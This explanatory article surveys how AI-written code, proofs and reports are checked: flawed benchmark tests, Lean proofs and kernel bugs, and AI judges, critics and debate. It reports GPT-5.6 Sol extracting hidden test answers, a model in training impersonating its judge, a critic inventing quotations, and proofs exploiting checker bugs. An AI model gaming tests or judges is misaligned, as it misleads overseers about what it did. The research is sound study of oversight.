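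METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt per patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers reviewed old issues without their usual automated tools. The repairs were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions. Some conditions favoured the models, such as METR's request that the maintainers overlook missing tests.

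The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the trend is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes only the leading model of each period. Models have improved considerably since late 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now. But the tests still don't measure code quality, so a project that relies on them alone won't know whether that quality has improved.

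### Tests that are wrong

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. OpenAI found far more false rejections in the same benchmark because it looked at problems that models kept failing. It took 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 problems, had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. This means at least about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark is flawed.

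In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For one problem, the tests load a function called get_annotation, a name chosen by the original developer. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another one fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. One description reports a single fault in a mathematics routine, but the tests cover three because the original pull request fixed all three.

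A model may pass such tests because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. SWE-bench's repairs are public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the repairs or problem descriptions from memory.

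OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent review.

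The pass rate of leading models on these tasks had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound one. Some of those passes may be due to tests that check too little, and others to memory or lucky guesses.

OpenAI says many of the flaws arose because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and not to judge other people's solutions. A company that uses its old tests to judge an AI agent's work may run into the same problem.

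### Work fitted to the test

A program can also pass its tests without doing the job. Suppose it should remove every number that appears more than once in a list, and the test uses [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The program can pass by returning [1, 3, 4] whenever it receives that exact list. Hiding the tests prevents this, as long as the programmer can't find them.

On one task set by METR (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software, though it believes the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

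METR's standard method counts the cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

When a model reads the expected answer, scoring the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability and scoring it as a success may overestimate it, because the model might or might not have been able to solve the task honestly. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but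 METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The standard method is the right one for someone who wants to use the work. If a program passes the tests because its author found the answers, there is no reason to expect correct results on other inputs.

### Faults that a specification exposes

Amrollahi and colleagues examined six faults in the code of three Python libraries, SymPy, scikit-learn and astropy. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's own tests. For each fault, the researchers wrote a short specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the repaired code meets and the faulty code violates.

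One of the faults involved derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. SymPy's function was meant to list the derangements of any list it received, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This makes no difference for [0, 1], which is already sorted. But given [1, 0], the function accepts the unchanged list as a derangement, because it differs from the sorted copy, [0, 1], in both positions. A tester who only tries lists in numerical order will never see the fault. The specification applies to every list and requires an accepted arrangement to differ from the original in every position.

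This is weaker evidence against testing than it may seem. Amrollahi and colleagues selected the six cases for clarity from about twenty attempts, and they wrote the specifications from reports of known faults. Anyone who knew about the derangement fault could have written a test using [1, 0]. A property-based test of the same condition would probably have found it after a few random lists, without a proof. Most of the benefit here comes from writing down the condition. The condition is still incomplete, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, because a function that rejects every arrangement also meets it.

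Amrollahi and colleagues also tested AI-written code, and confirmed no cases where the tests had accepted a wrong function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote small functions for 342 tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, the tests rejected 40 per cent of Claude's functions and 34 per cent of GPT-5.1's. Each model then tried to prove that its remaining functions were right or, failing that, wrong. For most of them, the models found no proof either way. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these functions are probably correct. But the functions are short and self-contained, so the result is weak evidence about a program the size of Bun, where 19 regressions got past more than a million checks.

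## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody has tested. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program has confirmed every step, so readers don't have to trust the author's reasoning. If the checking program works correctly, the statement follows from the proof's definitions and assumptions, but it may not be the statement that was wanted.

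### From a statement to an accepted proof

People write machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean is also a programming language, so a programmer can write a program in it and then prove things about that program.

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She writes the statement in Lean's notation, with "even" defined as "twice some whole number". She then writes the proof, mostly with tactics, which are commands that expand a definition, split a problem into cases or search a library for a useful result. Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a much more basic language. For even numbers *a* and *b*, this term takes a number that doubles to *a* and another that doubles to *b*, adds them, and gives a proof that their sum doubles to *a* + *b*.

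A small program called the kernel then checks the proof term against the statement. Many programming languages have a similar check, which rejects a function that returns text when it should return a number. In Lean, the statement specifies which terms count as proofs of it, and the kernel rejects any other term.

Tactics can be long programs with bugs, but a faulty tactic normally produces a term that the kernel rejects. The teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* says that "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". The same applies when an AI system writes the proof. Even if the system guessed or misunderstood the mathematics, the proof is valid if a sound kernel accepts the term. A proof term is a certificate, like the two factors of 8,051, but much longer.

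Anyone relying on the proof still has to examine four things:

- **The statement.** A proof that a sorting program returns its numbers in order doesn't rule out a program that always returns an empty list.
- **The definitions.** In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 minus 5 is 0. A theorem about bank balances could hold in Lean and be false at the bank.
- **The axioms**, meaning the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them. Lean has three standard ones. An author can add others, including the theorem itself, or fill a gap with a placeholder called "sorry". A Lean command lists everything of this kind that a theorem depends on.
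- **The checker.** A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through.

The axioms and the checker belong to the trusted base, which is everything that a proof relies on but does not establish. A small kernel keeps the trusted base small. According to Carneiro, Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly because complicated features had repeatedly caused errors in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant. Other programmers have since written independent kernels for Lean, including one in Rust called nanoda. Lean's developers point out in slides that a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

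### Dafny and Verus

Some programming languages do more of the proving automatically. In Dafny, the programmer writes conditions next to the code, stating what each function requires of its inputs and what must be true of its result. Loops usually also need an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every iteration. Dafny turns the code and the conditions into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for a proof. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

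When the solver succeeds, the programmer may not have to write any proof. The code may be wrong if the solver fails, or the solver may only need a hint, such as an extra intermediate claim. Relying on a successful result requires more trust than in Lean, because no small kernel checks a complete proof term at the end. The trusted base includes the solver and the software that translates code into formulas. Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted base "vast".

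They also say that solver-based proofs were too brittle for whole programs, because a minor edit to the code could make the solver fail. They have a stake in the comparison, but one of them, Leonardo de Moura, also created Z3, the solver that Dafny and Verus normally use. Newer tools aim to be as convenient as Dafny while using Lean's kernel to check proofs. In preliminary tests by Lean's developers, one of these tools, Velvet, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmark problems.

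### Thirteen million lines for a one-line statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and published a corrected version in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a gap. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem. The work took 11 days and about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output.

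According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements, and proved them. The result contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, several times the size of Mathlib, the community library it builds on.

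The agents made mistakes throughout. On the last morning, one reported that it had approved a false lemma (an intermediate claim) and that another agent had found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. The mistake could have wasted a lot of work, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because the kernel would still have had to accept a proof of the lemma.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that checks each theorem separately and assumes that the theorems used in its proof are true. Two theorems that each depend on the other could pass these checks, so Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem outside the platform. They then built the whole proof as a single Lean project, which fails to build if it contains a placeholder or a non-standard axiom. They also ran comparator, a tool from the non-profit that develops Lean, which confirmed that the theorem matched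 the one in a short reference file and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the proof.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator himself. He reports in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that the proof passed the check. Anthropic gave him access to a large machine for exploring the code, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. A full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

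A reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore almost all of the 13 million lines. The statement uses whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib defines. Claude also had to define far more difficult objects for the proof, such as modular curves, but even if it had defined one wrongly, the conclusion about whole numbers would still follow from the axioms. Readers who want to use the intermediate results have to be more careful, because Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases it needed. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general versions.

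The proof is also hard to read and maintain. Anthropic published it without comments, and about a fifth of its lines duplicate declarations found elsewhere in it. One update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26 per cent of the proof files. Buzzard writes on Xena that the work adds essentially nothing mathematically, because the formalisation follows the early literature and he was already 99.9 per cent sure the proof was right. But he is excited because AI systems may soon be able to check modern research in the same way, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts".

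### A verified compression program

Proofs about software depend more heavily on the choice of statement. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, returns exactly the original. By June, according to Lean's slides, a user-set maximum output size had replaced the one-gigabyte limit.

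A program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or readable by other zlib programs. The agents also proved properties of the compression format, and their program passed zlib's test suite.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked Claude to look for faults. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults outside it.

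One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file can have a recorded data size of several exabytes. lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests close to the largest possible amount of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes and the total wraps round to about 23. The runtime then reserves only that many bytes, and the program can write far beyond them. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in Java's search routine, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean's developers were reviewing a proposed fix when the blog's author updated the post.

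The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it probably isn't mainly due to the round-trip theorem, which concerns the program's results and not its memory use. In its own assessment, Claude credited Lean's type system, which rules out many such errors before anyone proves a theorem. Fuzzing of this kind mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so the 105 million runs are weaker evidence that the output is correct.

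### When the checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted, as did a week-old version of another kernel, nanoda. The disproof was wrong because it relied on a bug in each kernel.

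skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. Lean lets users define new types of data, and the kernel builds auxiliary types from some of these definitions. In one unusual case, part of a definition disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it, so an author could hide nonsense there. Lean's normal input software would have caught the nonsense, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. From there it was possible to prove a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement, true or false.

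The bug in nanoda was unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel, and nanoda's developers had learned of it and fixed it a week before the kernel bug came to light. The proof was built so that the old version of nanoda would accept the part that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. The developers added the missing check within an hour and released the fix the same day. Lean (2026) warned in the release note that the bug could get past comparator too, and advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions. A second checker adds much less protection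 if it shares code or design with the first.

Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable to that one. In August, Lean (2026) tightened the kernel's rules for unusual definitions again. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found bugs of this type in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

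In September the security company Trail of Bits found another way to derive a contradiction, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition step by step, or by compiling it and running it as an ordinary program, which is much faster. When one text-slicing function was given an extremely large starting position, the definition gave an empty text but the compiled program gave the whole text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

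The bug was not in the kernel. Lean adds an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code, and that axiom appeared in the short proof's list of axioms. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so this bug doesn't affect it. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem in the compiled function about three hours after the report, and they made the two methods agree five days after the report.

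A person writing an honest proof is very unlikely to hit any of these bugs. The risk is greater with an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because the training rewards a proof that exploits a kernel bug as much as a valid one. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers from its tests, and a model like that may well look for holes in a proof checker. Checking the proof with current versions of two separately written kernels still makes it much harder to construct a false proof that passes.

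### The dispute over Cryspen's cryptography

The company Cryspen develops cryptographic software and proves parts of it correct. Its library libcrux includes ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cryspen proves that this code computes the right results and never stops with an unexpected error. The proofs use F*, a language that relies on a solver.

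In February 2026 another company, Symbolic Software (2026), accused Cryspen of promising too much. In late 2025, libcrux had silently produced wrong output on some platforms, and Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had fixed the fault without telling the public. Kobeissi (2026) writes in *Verification Theatre* that the fault caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security services.

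Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He takes the blame for that fault, which was in unverified code for a case that his test machines never reached. Another fault was in an unverified wrapper around older code. He argues that Cryspen had never claimed to have verified all of libcrux, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts. He also points to HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years its developers twice found errors in its specifications, but most of its bugs were in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. He argues that verification is useful because it lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified code.

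Symbolic Software responded that he had left out four of the six vulnerabilities it had listed, including the two most dangerous. In one of those two, a counter could return to zero and make the software reuse numbers that must never repeat, which can expose messages. Symbolic Software then reported three errors in the material that Cryspen described as verified.

Two of the errors were in the specification of ML-KEM. One part of the standard rounds a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor first. The specification always added 1,664, the right amount for a neighbouring function, so in one setting it turned an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0. The other error was a missing conversion between two ways of writing the same data. Symbolic Software acknowledges that the program itself did both calculations correctly.

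A proof that correct code matches a wrong specification should fail, but Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The third error, a lemma stating that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit, survived because the default settings also skipped its proof, as the file was slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the full check, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified.

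Bhargavan's claim about the verified code largely holds for the program that users run, because none of the three errors made it give a wrong answer. The claim doesn't hold for the proofs, because users had reason to believe that a machine had checked the code against the standard, and no machine had checked these parts. A proof that nobody runs gives users no more assurance than a comment in the code. The dispute also shows why a claim that code is verified should come with a list of what the proofs cover, especially when the most serious faults are outside what they cover.

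By June, Kobeissi had counted thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but writes that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically. Verification has also found faults that other methods missed. According to Cryspen's slides for the OpenSSL Conference, work on the ML-KEM proofs exposed a weakness called KyberSlash, in which the time a division took could leak secrets. Several other libraries had the same weakness.

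### How well do models write verified code?

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert as a "project manager". In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program that met each one, with a proof that it did. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. These differences don't come only from the languages, because the three sets contained different problems, but solvers do much of the proving in Dafny and Verus.

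Those rates are now mainly of historical interest. lean-zip is a complete library rather than a benchmark exercise, and the Fermat proof is far larger than lean-zip. In another case, described in Lean's slides, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. The 39,000 lines of proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

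These are successes that their makers chose to publicise, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. In the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, the models usually couldn't prove their own small functions either right or wrong, possibly because they wrote the code first and attempted the proof afterwards. Correct code can be arranged in a way that makes proofs about it very difficult, and a programmer who plans to prove something about the code usually writes it differently from the start.

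A model can also make the job easier by rewriting a complicated program as a simpler one and proving the simpler one correct. The proof is valid, but it is about the wrong program. Whoever accepts the work has to confirm that the proven program is the one that will run.

### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed using proof to limit what an AI system does in the world. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI system that controls a reactor's cooling, the model would contain equations for temperature and water flow, and the specification would set a maximum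 temperature. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, committed £59 million to developing the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

Critics object that nobody can prove the world model right. A mathematician can choose the definition of an even number, but engineers have to discover how the reactor behaves, and a pump may corrode or a sensor may stick. Even computer chips have behaved differently from the models that programmers relied on. In an attack called Rowhammer, repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip changes the data stored next to it, and ordinary proofs about programs don't account for this.

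Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. The model can assume only that the pump delivers between 80 and 100 per cent of its normal flow, and the proof then covers every case in that range. Engineers can also compare the sensor readings with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a simple backup controller if the two diverge.

This is a good answer where engineers know roughly how large the errors can be. But allowing for more uncertainty makes the proof harder, and if the range is too wide, no controller can meet the specification. A wide range for the pump also doesn't cover a stuck sensor that nobody included in the model, and the backup controller may depend on the same sensor. The approach looks most promising for machines whose physics engineers have measured well. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that gives people advice, because nobody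 has reliable equations for how people will act on the advice.

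## Can AI systems check the work of AI systems?

Tests and proofs need a precise specification, and most office work doesn't have one. They can't determine whether a market report covers the right competitors or whether a letter to a patient is clear. A language model can read the report and assess it within seconds, and developers already use such assessments to compare and train models. But the model that checks the report may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

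### A judge with a grading guide

In the simplest design, one model acts as the judge. Its prompt contains the original request, the finished work and usually a grading guide, or rubric, that lists what good work must contain. The guide for a market report might give three points for correct sales totals and two for naming the main competitors. The judge decides whether the work meets each item and adds up the points. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two pieces of work and picks the better one.

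This design assumes that the guide lists what the client wants and that the judge can tell whether the work meets it. Researchers usually test the judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, did this with tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compared AI-produced work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took them over an hour. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time.

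Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50 per cent.

Graders agree much more when the grading guide has them check facts. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes items such as whether a computed value falls within a set tolerance, and people almost never disagree about them. But on the open-ended questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), even two human graders usually gave scores more than ten points apart.

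| Benchmark | What counts as agreement | AI judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | same preference, with half credit for a tie | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | same pass or fail on an item | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Business disciplines | scores within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |

An AI judge may also agree with the average expert more closely than individual experts agree with each other. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three human graders gave identical scores to only 3 of 20 statements, yet the AI grader's ranking of answers was close to the ranking by average human score. Such agreement makes an AI judge useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because the judge may overlook the same faults as the experts.

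### Order, length and style

Factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, affect an AI judge's verdict. If a judge sees every pair in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from that rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

A judge can look unbiased on average and still change many individual verdicts after a swap. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), several of them small models, kept their verdict in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that five judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly ever changed their verdicts.

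The order of the answers may therefore matter mainly for cheap judges, but companies with a lot of work to check have good reason to use them. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges, and all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

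Asking an AI judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, identifies its least reliable verdicts. Across four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), initial verdicts that changed when the order was reversed matched the reference answer 47 to 51 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Those that stayed the same matched it 60 to 69 per cent of the time, so at least three in ten were still wrong.

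AI judges also favour long answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, they chose the longer answer in 64.9 per cent of comparisons, but people chose it in 60.2 per cent, and a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for. The difference between judges and people is fairly small, but it grows when someone trains a model to exploit it.

Whether judges favour their own writing is harder to establish, because a judge's own answer may be better. A judge that can't solve a problem may also accept any plausible wrong answer, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's approval of its own wrong answers with its approval of wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

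*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compared the rank a judge gave its own medical answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the outside judges did. Removing the grading guide didn't weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the opposite when models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The two results may be compatible, because a selection has no writing style for a judge to recognise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based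 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference was stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own.

The GDPval grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with the experts when it graded work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. A judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies still share some mistakes.

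### A critic that points out faults

A critic is a model that lists alleged faults and their locations for a person to confirm or dismiss. If it flags line 40 of a program as failing on an empty list, the programmer can run the program on an empty list. A score of seven out of ten, by contrast, gives the reader nothing to check. Using a critic relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, and on the critic missing few of them.

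McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63 per cent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

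A weaker AI model can take the person's place as judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the proposer's defense of its solution.

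The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, reducing the judges' false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves when a critic was involved, and summarised its objections as evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it checks better than the judge and the judge verifies its claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

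### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person. Suppose they debate whether a tenant may leave a lease early. One model argues yes, and the other quotes a clause on page 60 that forbids it. The judge can read that clause instead of the whole lease. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, so that honesty is the best strategy for both models.

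Early tests of debate gave mixed results. In experiments by Khan and others in 2024, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Zachary Kenton and others found smaller gains that same year when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. So some of the benefit in the first experiments probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

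*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The study analysed 507 decisions by people across five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change.

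Guessing would give 50 per cent, so debate moved people from below chance to somewhat above it. Small groups did better when they voted and weighted each vote by confidence, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

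The study also casts some doubt on the idea that truth has the advantage. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave the copies different prior beliefs, and had them discuss a debate they had read. A copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone wrong answers were corrected more often than lone right answers were abandoned.

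### Training against a judge

These judges all assessed work from models that had not been trained to get favourable verdicts from them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdict is the score that training maximises, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge was wrong.

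With the judge alone, scores kept rising but accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert commentary that impersonated the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such commentary. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, reading each solution and earning a reward when the judge rejected that solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the judge alone and 77.3 for training on the true answers. The gain over the judge alone is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

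The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply then restored much of the accuracy, though replies had added nothing with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

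### Rewarding work that a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier training teaches a model to produce work that is easier to check. In the version that Kirchner and others published in 2024, a large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a much smaller one (the verifier) learns to predict which are right. Training rewards a "helpful" prover for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier then learns from both provers' solutions, and the cycle repeats. Kirchner's team found that people working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately after this training.

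The method assumes that a person can follow anything a small model can. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, so the method is only indirectly relevant to reports and designs.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a prover as checkable if there is a verifier that it can always convince when its answer is right, and that no argument can trick into accepting a wrong answer. Training one model to be both right and easy to check can make it right less often, which is the "tax" in the title. The paper proposes leaving the solver as it is and training a second model to rewrite the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the second model must still argue for it, and a verifier that meets the definition will reject the argument.

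### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and a team rejects any work that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of errors. If each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 10 per cent, because the second checker catches nothing that the first misses.

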